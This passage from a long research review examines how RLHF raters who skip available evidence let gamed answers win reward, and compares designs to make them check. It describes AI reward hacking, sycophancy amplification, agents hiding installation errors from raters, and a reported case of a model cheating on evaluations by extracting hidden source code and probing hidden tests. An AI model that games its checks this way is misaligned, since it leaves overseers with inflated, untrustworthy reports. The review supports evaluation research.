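The experimenters would also have to keep the kind of raters whom Wen and colleagues dismissed. They could exclude people who don't understand the instructions, but not people who approve everything, because the experiment is meant to find out why they do that. Having each rater judge several dozen programs would make the experiment more like the job and help distinguish tired raters from those who need an excuse. A tired rater should skip the button more often as the session goes on, whatever the pay, while one who needs an excuse might start pressing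 it again as the excuse becomes less convincing.

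## What does unexamined feedback do to the trained model?

Reward models learn from raters' choices, not their reasons, so an approval from a rater who was avoiding bad news affects training in the same way as one from a rater in a hurry. Both do more damage than random mistakes, because a rater who doesn't look at the evidence tends to pick whichever answer looks better, and gaming makes a bad answer look better. The support for this is mostly theoretical, though experiments with automated checkers back up part of it. Nobody seems to have trained a model on feedback from raters who had declined to look at evidence.

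### Two ways of being wrong

Suppose raters compare an honest answer with a gamed one, such as an exact passenger count whose source doesn't contain it. Raters who open the source still prefer the gamed answer 10% of the time, because they sometimes misread the page. Those who don't open it prefer the gamed answer 70% of the time. If a share q of the raters look, the share of comparisons that the gamed answer wins is

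0.1q + 0.7(1 − q) = 0.7 − 0.6q

It wins a majority whenever fewer than a third of the raters look.

Running the Bradley-Terry formula backwards turns the share of wins, p, into the difference in scores that the reward model will learn:

r(gamed) − r(honest) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The table compares these raters with a second group, in which those who don't look toss a coin instead of picking the better-looking answer.

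| Share who look | Gamed answer wins, others go by looks | Its lead in score | Gamed answer wins, others toss a coin | Its lead in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | +0.85 | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 58% | +0.32 | 42% | −0.32 |
| 33.3% | 50% | 0 | 37% | −0.55 |
| 60% | 34% | −0.66 | 26% | −1.05 |
| 100% | 10% | −2.20 | 10% | −2.20 |

Raters who choose at random without examining the answers weaken the training signal but never reverse it. Even if only 20% of raters examine the answers, the honest answer still comes out ahead, and collecting more ratings makes its lead clearer. But if the other 80% judge by appearance instead of choosing at random, the answer gamed to look good comes out ahead.

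The threshold of one third depends on how good the gamed answer looks. If raters who don't check prefer it 55% of the time, only 11% of raters need to check, but if they prefer it 90% of the time, half of all raters need to. These percentages are illustrative. The false positive rates that Wen and colleagues measured can't replace them, because their raters judged one output at a time instead of choosing between two.

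### More ratings, same mistake

Collecting more ratings doesn't help if the new raters behave like the old ones. With 20% looking, 100 comparisons would put the gamed answer's share of wins between about 48% and 68%, so the honest answer could still be ahead. With 10,000 comparisons, the range narrows to 57 to 59%, and the principal can be confident of the wrong conclusion. Majority voting makes things worse, since one rater picks the gamed answer 58% of the time, while a panel of 101 picks it about 95% of the time.

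Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give a general formula for this. If something shifts the preferences of a fraction f of ratings by an amount δ, the average preference moves from p₀ to

p₀ + f·δ

In the example, p₀ is the 10% that would result if every evaluator looked, f is the 80% who don't, and δ is 60 percentage points, which gives 58% again. The number of ratings doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more ratings can't remove the shift.

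Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk instead propose that stressful working conditions make raters favour emotionally validating answers. They haven't tested this, and most of the evidence of strain they cite comes from content moderation. Their formula doesn't depend on that explanation, and they note that it holds for a systematic shift of any origin.

Shared conditions can also mislead a principal about how much evidence it has. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between ratings within a group is 0.1. Their ratings are then worth only about 48 independent ones. The bias stays the same, but a principal who treats them as 1,000 independent ratings will be far too sure of the result.

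Agreement between raters would not reliably reveal the problem either. In the example, two raters agree 58% of the time whether nobody looks or two-thirds look, but when they agree, it is mostly on the gamed answer in the first case and on the honest one in the second.

### From a small lead to a habit

A lead of 0.32 may seem harmless, but training can magnify it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user's false beliefs. In their analysis, if training is ideal and carries the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the odds of one answer over another change by a simple rule:

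new odds = old odds × e^(β × lead in score)

Here β measures how hard training pushes for high scores relative to the penalty. The next table applies the rule to a model that games 20% of its answers before training.

| Raters | Lead of the gamed answer | Gaming after training, β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% look, others go by looks | +0.32 | 26% | 56% | 86% |
| 20% look, others toss a coin | −0.32 | 15% | 5% | 1% |
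| 60% look, others go by looks | −0.66 | 11% | 1% | Under 0.1% |

The first two rows have the same number of attentive raters and opposite results.

Shapira and colleagues also show that average scores can be a poor guide to the effects of strong training. Suppose 60% of raters check overall, but hardly any check the most polished 5% of gamed answers, which score 2 points above the honest answer. The other 95% score 0.8 below it, so gamed answers score 0.66 below it on average. At β = 1, training reduces gaming from 20% to about 17%. Stronger training, at β = 5, raises it to more than 99%, because nearly all of the model's answers now come from that most polished 5%. A principal who looked only at the average score would expect gaming to fall.

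If the starting model never games its answers, the old odds are zero, and this kind of training has nothing to magnify. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured sycophantic answers and that this shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. Their formula assumes that training finds the best possible policy for a fixed reward model, so the percentages above show the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

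### What happens with automated checkers

Some effects of unexamined feedback have been easier to test with software in place of human raters. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automated check, such as a set of tests, decides whether an output earns a reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in such checks and concluded that the pattern of errors matters more than their frequency.

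In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions at random. The model's score on a set of maths problems still rose from about 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when every reward was correct. But random mistakes do not always average out. A different model collapsed when the researchers reversed only 30%, and random errors can also lower the final result when training time is limited.

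Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes experiments on simple tasks in which the researchers chose the checker's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the advantage was too small.

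*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a threshold for random errors that resembles the one-third rule. In its mathematical model, training improves the answers only if the checker approves right answers more often than wrong ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* found that comparing these two approval rates doesn't reliably predict the result of training when the errors follow a pattern.

Rewarding bad outputs doesn't always ruin a model. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained a model on programming tasks whose tests let some wrong programs through. This inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, and close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. Yet on tasks outside the training set, any harm stayed within a margin set in advance. Gupta and Joshi's explanation is that the model couldn't turn these errors into a trick that worked elsewhere.

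Unexamined human ratings are probably closer to the "python" case. A model can put a confident tone, an exact number or a working link into almost any answer, whereas it can exploit a gap in one task's tests only on that task. But human raters are less consistent than a checker that always rewards the same word. If enough of them check the answers, these features may raise ratings too rarely for the model to learn to add them.

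### Hiding failures and showing off

The two-answer example treats gaming as something the model either does or doesn't do. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) derive what behaviour RLHF produces when raters see only part of what happened. Their rater sees a record of the model's work, forms a belief about what actually happened, and judges the work by its expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF then trains the model to make its work look as good as possible to the rater.

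If the policy that looks best to the rater isn't the best one, it has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy, so the difference between apparent and true value is larger for it. That difference equals the amount by which the rater overrates the work minus the amount by which she underrates it, so she must overrate this policy's work more, underrate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of two failures follows, provided that the same events always produce the same record. In deceptive inflation, the model looks better because the rater overrates it more. In overjustification, the model gives up real value to stop her underrating it. Neither failure requires an intention to deceive.

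Their example of the first failure is an AI agent that installs software and can hide error messages, while the rater reads only the log. If the log doesn't mention a program, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failed installation. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden one is worth −6 because it is harder to fix later, and skipping the program is worth 0. A rater who thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure values a log that doesn't mention the program at −3. Hiding a failure therefore raises its apparent value from −5 to −3 but lowers its true value from −5 to −6. Hiding a failure lowers its apparent value only if the rater is more than 83% sure that a missing entry means a hidden failure.

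Suspicion can cause the second failure. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can produce a long log proving it succeeded, which the rater would rather not read. If she distrusts silence too much, RLHF teaches the agent to produce the log every time. Similarly, a model might pad a simple, correct factual answer with citations because raters distrust short ones. Telling raters to be more suspicious without getting them to look at the evidence may therefore only replace one failure with the other.

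### Can the principal correct for what raters didn't see?

If the principal knows what raters saw and believed, it can try to work out the values behind their choices. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated rater in four versions of the installation examples. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of them, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three. They consider one of the three successes lucky, because their theory predicted that the feedback would still be ambiguous in that case.

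In the fourth version, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so the rater's choices revealed only the average value of the two cases. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely and values what she sees at 5, both could be worth 5, or one could be worth 0 and the other 10. It is impossible to determine which is true from any amount of such feedback, and in some cases a wrong guess leads to a worse policy than standard RLHF does.

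Lang and colleagues prove that, without such ambiguity, small errors about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the values the principal infers. But the principal still needs a fairly accurate account of what each rater believes, which the researchers admit is hard to get because people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex task.

### When the rater chose the blind spot

In Lang and colleagues' theory, the record the rater sees depends only on what the model did. A rater who can open more evidence partly decides what she sees, which changes the analysis in several ways.

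A rater's decision to look at the evidence may depend on what she suspects, and if she is avoiding bad news, she may check the most suspicious answers least. Suppose one comparison in ten includes a gamed answer, and raters look at the evidence in 20% of those comparisons and 64% of the others. Overall, they look in about 60% of comparisons, well above the one-third threshold. But the score of gamed answers depends only on the 20% rate, so these answers still gain a lead of 0.32. A principal who monitored the overall rate would think the feedback was sound.

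The rater may also judge more generously than her beliefs warrant, and modelling her beliefs repairs the feedback only if she acts on them. Suppose she privately thinks there is a 50% chance that the silent log hides a failure, but gives the agent the benefit of the doubt by judging as if the chance were 10%. She then values the log at −0.6 instead of −3. A principal who knows her private belief and corrects for it will infer that a hidden failure is worth −1.2, because half of −1.2 is −0.6. Since a visible failure is worth −5, this correction makes hiding a failure score better than showing it.

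Training might even favour answers that discourage raters from checking them. If raters are less likely to check answers that come with a long log or a tedious source, they will choose bad answers of this kind more often. A principal who found this pattern couldn't tell whether raters were avoiding the effort of checking or the problems they might find.

One advantage of a chosen blind spot is that the evidence still exists. If raters leave test reports unopened, the principal can have someone open a sample of them later, whereas nobody can recover what happened on the far side of a robot's hand if the camera never filmed it. Lang and colleagues suggest combining cheap judgments based on partial information with expensive ones based on full information, which would be much easier if the full information were already available.

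### Effort goes where the ratings point

Besides gaming its ratings outright, a model can neglect whatever raters don't check. Economists have long known that workers with several tasks put more effort into the ones their employer can measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 model of this behavior to AI training.

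In their version, the model divides a limited amount of effort among several qualities. It acts partly on the evaluation's weights and partly on the principal's true ones, with a parameter λ for the evaluation's share of the influence. If a quality has true weight w and evaluation weight r, its distortion index is

D = λ·(r / w) + (1 − λ)

A quality that the evaluation misses has r = 0, so its index is 1 − λ, the lowest possible value. Wang and Huang prove that such qualities never get more effort than the principal would want, and usually get less.

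Suppose the principal cares equally about how clearly an answer reads and how well its sources support it, λ is 0.6, and quality grows with the square root of effort. If raters judge clarity correctly but never open the sources, D is 1 for clarity and 0.4 for source support. The model then puts 86% of its effort into clarity and 14% into source support, which leaves source support 47% worse than it would be with an equal split. If raters give source support a fifth of its proper weight because only a fifth of them check it, its share of effort rises to 21%. At three-fifths of the proper weight, its share reaches 37%, which is still less than half.

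Because effort is limited, the share a quality gets depends on how its weight compares with the others'. Wang and Huang go too far when they say that a measured quality gets too little effort whenever the evaluation gives it less than its true weight. In the example, if raters gave clarity only half its proper weight and still ignored the sources, clarity would get 75% of the effort, which is too much. A principal should therefore use the index to compare qualities, not to judge one alone.

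They also predict that the problem will get worse as models use more tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 20 tools form 190, and each pair may fail in its own way. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share of possible faults it covers shrinks towards zero. In the database that Zhao and colleagues describe, for example, features worked alone but failed together. But a single test can cover many combinations, so counting pairs may exaggerate how much a principal has to check.

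Wang and Huang's analysis is entirely theoretical, and they leave testing it to future work. It also assumes that the principal determines what the evaluation covers, but with human raters, coverage depends on what they choose to open. A principal can add a link to every source so that raters can check them, but if nobody follows the links, training rewards accurate sourcing no more than it did before.

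### One model, 11 hours or more than 270

The clearest measured case of how much inspection can change a result comes from testing a finished model, not from training one. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

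The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used prohibited methods. In one task, the model obtained hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

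| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably. METR judged from other evidence, including benchmark scores OpenAI supplied, that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

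METR looked for cheating, found it and reported how much it affected the results, so none of this is evidence that anyone avoided looking. But an evaluator who recorded only whether each task passed would have got the last figure in the table, which is more than 20 times the first. Even the 11.3-hour figure depends on how well METR looked, because any cheating it missed still counts as success.

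## Which evaluation designs make raters look?

A principal that wants raters to open the evidence can pay them to do so, change what the rating page shows, give the search to somebody else, or have another model do it. Nobody seems to have compared these designs on raters who were free to decline evidence of gaming. Narrower research supports each design: mathematical models of pay, one small experiment with online raters, dictator games, and studies of people who take advice from AI.

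### A bonus for passing inspection

A principal has to measure how carefully raters work before it can pay them for careful ratings. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues describe a rater by one number, η, the share of comparisons she judges carefully. She chooses at random on the rest. The principal can't see η, so it estimates η by inspecting n of her ratings.

It can ask an expert to judge the same comparisons and count how often the two agree. The chance that they agree on any one comparison is

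(1 + c·η) / 2

where c measures how clear-cut the comparisons are. If everybody prefers the same answer, c is 1, so a careful rater always agrees with the expert and a coin-tosser agrees half the time. But if people split 70 to 30 on every pair, c is only 0.16. A perfectly careful rater then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and it takes about 240 inspected ratings to tell her from a coin. For three of the four real datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal test needs 100 to 500. A principal that can afford so many expert judgments, they point out, might as well have the experts do the rating.

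Their cheaper method shows the rater some comparisons twice. If a careful rater contradicts herself on 5% of the repeats and a rater who answers at random does so on half of them, about five repeats are roughly as informative as the 240 expert checks. This saving applies only to detecting raters who answer at random.

The principal then pays a base wage, plus a bonus if enough of the inspected ratings pass. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), from largely the same team, extends the analysis to a wider range of tests. Both papers find that inspecting more ratings helps much less than ordinary statistics would suggest.

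Suppose a rater works comfortably above the pass mark, and that with 100 inspected ratings she still has a 10% chance of failing through bad luck. If she never changed how she worked, that chance would shrink exponentially, to about 1% with 200 ratings. But a rater who is almost certain to pass gains next to nothing from her last bit of care, so she relaxes until she is only just above the mark. The more ratings the principal inspects, the closer to the mark she can safely work. Her chance of failing therefore falls only at the rate

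Θ(1/√(n log n))

where Θ means "in proportion to, apart from a constant factor". Going from 100 ratings to 200 now cuts the chance from 10% to about 6.6%, and getting it down to 1% takes around 5,400.

The principal pays for those failures because most people dislike risk, so a rater who does everything asked of her wants extra money to accept the chance of losing the bonus anyway. If raters didn't mind risk, one inspected rating would be enough in theory. Paying a little for each rating that passes, instead of one bonus at a threshold, shrinks the principal's loss faster, in proportion to 1/n, and Liu and colleagues prove that no contract can beat that rate. But paying per rating gives the principal less control over how careful the rater chooses to be, according to Liu, Cai and colleagues.

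These models of effort leave out the kind of carelessness that does the most damage in training, which is judging answers by appearance. In the models, a rater who makes less effort chooses more randomly. In one version, a rater who would pick the better answer 88% of the time at full effort picks it 73% of the time at half effort and 50% at none. The modeled rater never comes to prefer the worse answer, but raters who go by appearances can. If the expert who inspects those raters also goes by appearances, the bonus rewards them for it.

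### Golden questions

A golden question is a rating task with a known answer, mixed in with the others to check the rater. Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two requirements from their theory. The answer has to be certain, because when people split evenly on a question, a thoughtful choice looks the same as a random one. The question also has to look like all the others, or raters will be careful only on the golden questions.

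A reward model can be used to find golden questions cheaply. If it gives a probability p that people prefer the first answer, its certainty is 2·|p − ½|, which ranges from 0 when p is ½ to 1 when p is 0 or 1. The comparisons with the highest certainty become the golden questions, though experts may remove mistakes first. On the most certain tenth of comparisons, the reward model agreed with the recorded human choice more than 90% of the time in most of the six datasets tested. The recommended set has a few dozen to a hundred questions, because raters can find ways around a small set.

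The experiment had 90 participants from Prolific. Each was asked to choose the safer of two chatbot answers for nine prompts, two of which were golden questions, and could earn a bonus worth half the base pay for getting both golden questions right. For half of the participants, the golden questions looked like the other prompts, while for the rest they included an instruction to select a particular answer, as survey attention checks often do.

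| Golden questions | Accuracy on the other seven, if she passed | If she failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction added | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that the disguised questions are better at identifying careful raters. That is plausible, but the table is weak evidence for it. The difference between the two gaps is four points, and with 45 people in each row and seven questions per person, chance alone would typically shift it by about five. The experiment also doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because every participant could earn it.

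The participants also had everything they needed on the screen. A golden question gives a rater a reason to open hidden evidence only if she would probably get the question wrong without it. Suppose she judges 400 answers, including 20 golden questions, and needs 18 of those right for the bonus. If she can judge all 20 correctly by appearance, she can earn the bonus without opening any sources.

Now suppose that five of the 20 have faults that show only in the evidence. She gets each of those right 30% of the time if she doesn't look and 90% if she does, and she always gets the other 15 right. Her chance of earning the bonus is 16% if she never looks and 99% if she always looks. If each look takes 50 cents' worth of her time, opening everything takes $200 worth, so the bonus has to exceed about $241 before always looking beats never looking. Even then, she does best by looking at roughly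 two-thirds of the answers, which saves $70 worth of time and leaves her an 82% chance of the bonus. Cutting back on looking in this way is also what slows the bonus test.

Choosing golden questions by the reward model's confidence works against getting raters to check sources. The model is likely to be most confident where the better answer is obvious without checking. It could also be confident in the wrong answer. If it was trained on judgments from raters who hardly ever opened a source, it may score a polished fabrication well above an honest guess. A rater who did open the source would then lose her bonus for correctly disagreeing with the golden answer.

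Planting faults lets the principal know the right verdict without relying on anybody's rating. For example, the principal can change the passenger count in a sound answer so that the cited report no longer supports it, or break the connection between two features of a working database. But planted faults may not resemble the ones that training produces. Raters who learn to look for altered numbers may miss a program that looks up stored results instead of computing them, and the principal has to keep inventing faults as the model finds new ways to game the evaluation.

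Planting faults also helps keep raters vigilant as models improve. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research in which the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable, because they spend their effort on outputs that are almost always correct. Some organisations might rationally prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. In the decision model used earlier, if a look costs 50 cents and catches 80% of faults, a rater needs a bonus of $62.50 per catch when 1% of answers are bad. If the principal plants faults in another 5% and pays for those catches too, the bonus needed falls to $10.42. In its agenda, UK AISI lists the same problem for people who audit AI systems and must stay alert for rare failures in nearly flawless work, but it asks for remedies and reports none. Planting does mean that 5% of the ratings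 go to answers the principal already understands.

### Paying raters to agree

Someone has to plant the faults in a planted-fault check. Peer prediction is meant to work without known answers, by paying each rater according to how well her judgments match another rater's. Paying for agreement alone fails because raters who approve everything always agree. Dasgupta and Ghosh, whose 2013 work Liu and colleagues list among the contracts that compare raters, removed the incentive to approve everything. In outline, the principal bases pay on how often two raters agree on the same output, minus how often they agree on unrelated outputs. Raters who approve everything agree 100% of the time in both cases, so they earn nothing.

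Suppose half of all programs fail their hidden tests, and a rater who looks at the result judges correctly 90% of the time. Two raters who both look will agree 82% of the time when they judge the same program, and their judgments of two different programs will match 50% of the time. If each rater is paid $1 multiplied by the difference between those two rates, each earns 32 cents per program on average.

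But half of the programs are also neatly presented, which raters can see at a glance. Suppose they recognise neatness 95% of the time, and neatness has nothing to do with passing the hidden tests. Two raters who both approve the neat programs then agree about 90% of the time, again compared with 50% for unrelated programs.

| | The other rater looks | The other rater goes by neatness |
|---|---|---|
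| She looks | 32 cents | 0 |
| She goes by neatness | 0 | 40 cents |

Raters earn more by judging presentation than by judging the work, and they also save the effort of looking. The payment rule measures whether two raters picked up the same information about a program, whatever that information was. A rater who opens the test results while everyone else judges by neatness earns nothing for it. If gamed programs tend to be neater than honest ones, which is likely when training has rewarded neatness, she disagrees with the others more often than chance and loses money.

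A principal could mix in trusted raters who always look. With these numbers, though, looking pays more only when over 56% of the other raters already look, even ignoring the time it takes. Peer prediction can help keep raters careful, but it can't be relied on to make a careless group start looking. Planting a few dozen faults would probably be more effective and cost less.

### Who has to click?

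All these payments work by making the evidence worth looking at. When the evidence is a single line, such as a test result, the principal can change the page the rater sees instead of the pay. Grossman (2014), in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, tested this kind of change in the dictator game with hidden payoffs.

| What the screen required | Dictators who stayed ignorant | The same design on a rating page |
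|---|---|---|
| A click to learn the payoffs | 45% | An optional button |
| A click either way, to learn them or not | 25% | A choice between "show the result" and "rate without it" |
| A click to stay ignorant | 3% | The result appears unless she declines it |

Few design changes in this literature have an effect as large as making people ask to stay ignorant, which cut the share who did so from 45% to 3%. In the working-paper version of *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, Grossman argues that people can use ignorance as an excuse to avoid an awkward choice only if it comes about passively. Having to ask for it reveals, even to themselves, that they are avoiding the choice.

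Carelessness could also account for much of the drop. In Exley and Kessler's studies, a forced choice roughly halved avoidance even among participants with nothing selfish to excuse, and Grossman's fall from 45% to 25% is almost the same size. Larson and Capra also forced a choice, using folders, yet about half of their dictators stayed ignorant. Their experiment was too small to outweigh the rest, but it suggests that the 25% figure may vary between experiments. The cause matters little to a principal here, because a forced choice seems to reduce both careless and strategic skipping, and putting the result on the page nearly eliminates both.

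Raters may not read evidence even when it is displayed. The dictators in Grossman's experiment had only two small numbers to read, but a rater may get a 2,900-line table or a 60-page report, and showing it by default doesn't make it quick to read. Compulsory display therefore suits evidence that someone has already reduced to a line, such as the share of hidden tests passed, a warning that the agent edited its own tests, or the source sentence that should contain the passenger count. Wording may help too, since Chan found that loan officers avoided explanations less when he framed them as purely financial.

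A principal could also borrow a design from the working paper, in which some dictators chose an option for each of the two possible payoff tables before learning which one applied. Most of them then looked, even though the default was not to, presumably because looking no longer forced a decision. A principal could similarly ask raters what score a program deserves if it passes the hidden suite and what score it deserves if it fails, then show them the result and record the matching score. Ignorance would not help a rater who prefers not to know, because she would already have said what a failing program deserves. This requires two judgments instead of one, and nobody seems to have tried it with raters.

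### Making rejection as cheap as approval

Raters sometimes avoid evidence because of what they would have to do after seeing it. *Inconvenient Truths* (2014) describes an experiment that varied how much the fair option cost the person choosing and how much it benefited others. Ignorance and selfish behaviour both increased when the fair option cost more, while the size of the benefit had little effect. Subsidising the fair option therefore makes people more likely to choose it and more willing to find out whether they should.

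For raters, the equivalent is to pay for the time a rejection takes. Paying a rater $1.50 for the three-minute write-up in the earlier examples, or replacing the write-up with a menu that takes five seconds, removes that reason not to look. Paying more than her time is worth would create a new problem, because she could profit by rejecting sound work without opening anything.

In this experiment, larger stakes for other people barely changed what participants did. This suggests that a cheaper remedy, explaining to raters how much harm a bad rating can do to users, may do little to make them look. The comparison is loose because the participants were dividing money rather than judging work, but a principal with a limited budget would do better to shorten the rejection form than to open the guidelines with an appeal to raters' concern for users.

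### One person searches, another decides

A rater who both looks for faults and gives the verdict has some reason to hope that she finds nothing. The principal can split the job between two people. One searches for faults and is paid for each confirmed one, as software companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. The other reads the searcher's report and rates the output. The searcher has no approval of her own to defend, and she earns more by finding more faults. The rater doesn't have to decide whether to look for faults, because she already has the report.

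The reward for confirmed faults and the penalty for wrong reports both need to be set carefully. Suppose one answer in ten is bad and the searcher earns $7 for each confirmed fault. Without a penalty, she can report every answer unread and earn an average of 70 cents per answer, more than she would make by checking. Deducting 80 cents for each unconfirmed report turns that into a small loss. The deduction hardly discourages honest reports, since she still gains on average by reporting any answer she thinks has more than about a 10% chance of being bad. Checking properly now earns her 6 cents an answer after the cost of her time, which is too little to rely on, so in practice the principal would also have to pay her by the hour or raise the reward.

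A reported fault is easy to confirm when a failed test proves it. It is harder to confirm when the supposed fault is a misleading summary, and the searcher may then spend her time arguing over trifles. The rater can also dismiss the report. She has less of an excuse than someone who never saw it, but if most reports turn out to be petty, she can justify ignoring this one by saying that the searcher complains about everything.

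No experiment on AI ratings seems to have tested this division between examining and deciding, but scientific conferences have long used it. Reviewers examine the papers, and area chairs rely on their reports when they recommend a decision. This division doesn't guarantee that reviewers do the examining themselves. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), 662 of the 1,311 reviewers (50.5%) who answered a question about language model use at the machine-learning conference ICML had used one. Some of that use complied with the policy ICML had assigned them. Violations often resulted from workload and uncertainty about what the policy allowed. One reviewer no longer felt that they completely owned their review, and another said the model may sometimes have changed their final judgment.

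Those reviewers earned nothing for finding a flaw, so they resemble salaried reviewers more than reviewers paid for each confirmed flaw. With payment per confirmed flaw, both the reviewer and the principal would have less reason to care whether the reviewer or a chatbot found it.

### Letting a model search

If a chatbot may do the searching, the principal can run one and show its criticisms to the rater. OpenAI tested this with CriticGPT, a model trained to point out mistakes in code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, and that people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring errors. It also found hundreds of errors in training data that raters had marked as flawless, but it sometimes invented bugs. People working with CriticGPT invented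 fewer bugs than it did alone and caught about as many real ones.

AI critics are much stronger now, but the newest comparisons often don't measure how many flaws they catch. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* describes a 2026 study in which Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard compared 134 human reviews of research papers with reviews by Anthropic's Claude Opus. A second AI model judged the AI review better in every pair. Three former journal editors looked at ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time, which would be 26 of 30 judgments if each editor judged all ten. The editors rated the quality of the reviews but did not establish whether the weaknesses described in them were real, so a critic that wrote fluently but often invented problems could have scored well.

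Suppose a critic checks 100 answers, 10 of them bad, and flags 80% of the bad answers and 15% of the sound ones. It raises about 22 warnings, of which eight are right, and misses two bad answers.

| | Share that are bad | Bonus needed for a 50-cent look |
|---|---|---|
| All answers, no critic | 10% | $6.25 |
| Answers with a warning | 37% | $1.68 |
| Answers without a warning | 2.5% | $24.53 |

The critic helps a rater who is saving effort mainly by making it much more worthwhile to look where it raises a warning. She will stop looking at answers without warnings, so whatever the critic misses will go unexamined, and training will favour the kinds of gaming that the critic tends to miss. To prevent this, the principal could plant some of its golden questions among the answers without warnings.

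An automatic warning, like any other compulsory display, shows a possible error to a rater who would rather not know about it. But 63% of the warnings in this example are false, so she has a respectable reason to ignore all of them. The remedy is to make the critic attach evidence she can check in seconds, such as an input that crashes the program or the passage that contradicts the claim.

### When the help is too persuasive

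The opposite danger is that raters believe whatever the model tells them. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest relevant experiment, in which 228 people made 3,002 decisions on 48 proposals submitted to a global health competition. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of them were experts and 156 were community screeners. Some worked alone, some saw only a recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. GPT-4, now an old model, supplied the recommendations and rationales, according to a UMass announcement of a talk on the study.

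The written rationales made people follow the AI more often without improving their decisions. Versions of the study disagree about whether the rationales also cancelled the benefit of AI help. In the 2025 abstract, Lane and colleagues report that both groups with AI help did better than people working alone. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. Both versions have the same number of evaluators, so the change probably comes from the analysis. An even earlier version, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024), *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, found that people who engaged more deeply with the AI's reasons for failing a proposal on subjective grounds agreed with it more, particularly when it gave a bare recommendation. Because the drafts differ so much, the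 safest conclusion is that rationales increased compliance without improving decisions, and it is less certain that they removed the whole benefit of AI help.

The direction of the mistakes matters for critics because their job is to argue for rejection. Wright reports that the rationales were especially effective when the AI advised rejection, and that they led evaluators to turn down proposals an independent expert panel would have advanced. They also suppressed "productive overrides," in which a person rightly goes against the AI. A rater who treats a critic's argument as proof will approve less gaming, but she may also fail good work, and a model trained on her ratings will learn to avoid whatever the critic wrongly faults.

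Other recent work broadly agrees, though similar cautions apply to the strength of its evidence. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of the AI's errors when it explained itself and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. In a revised version, the differences among the four kinds of support fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the researchers now conclude that no single kind works everywhere. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a study of doctors and laypeople in which explanations could do more harm than good in some situations. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, paying people for accuracy reduced their reliance on wrong answers but didn't end it.

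Asking raters to justify their verdicts may be a weak safeguard. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal analysis work with an AI agent on a policy question. At each of four decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the participants chose that option 86% of the time. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Following the agent was not an error, since neither option was wrong, but a principal who read those justifications would have taken the participants for informed, independent experts. A written reason shows that a rater can state a case for her rating, but she may have taken that case from a critic.

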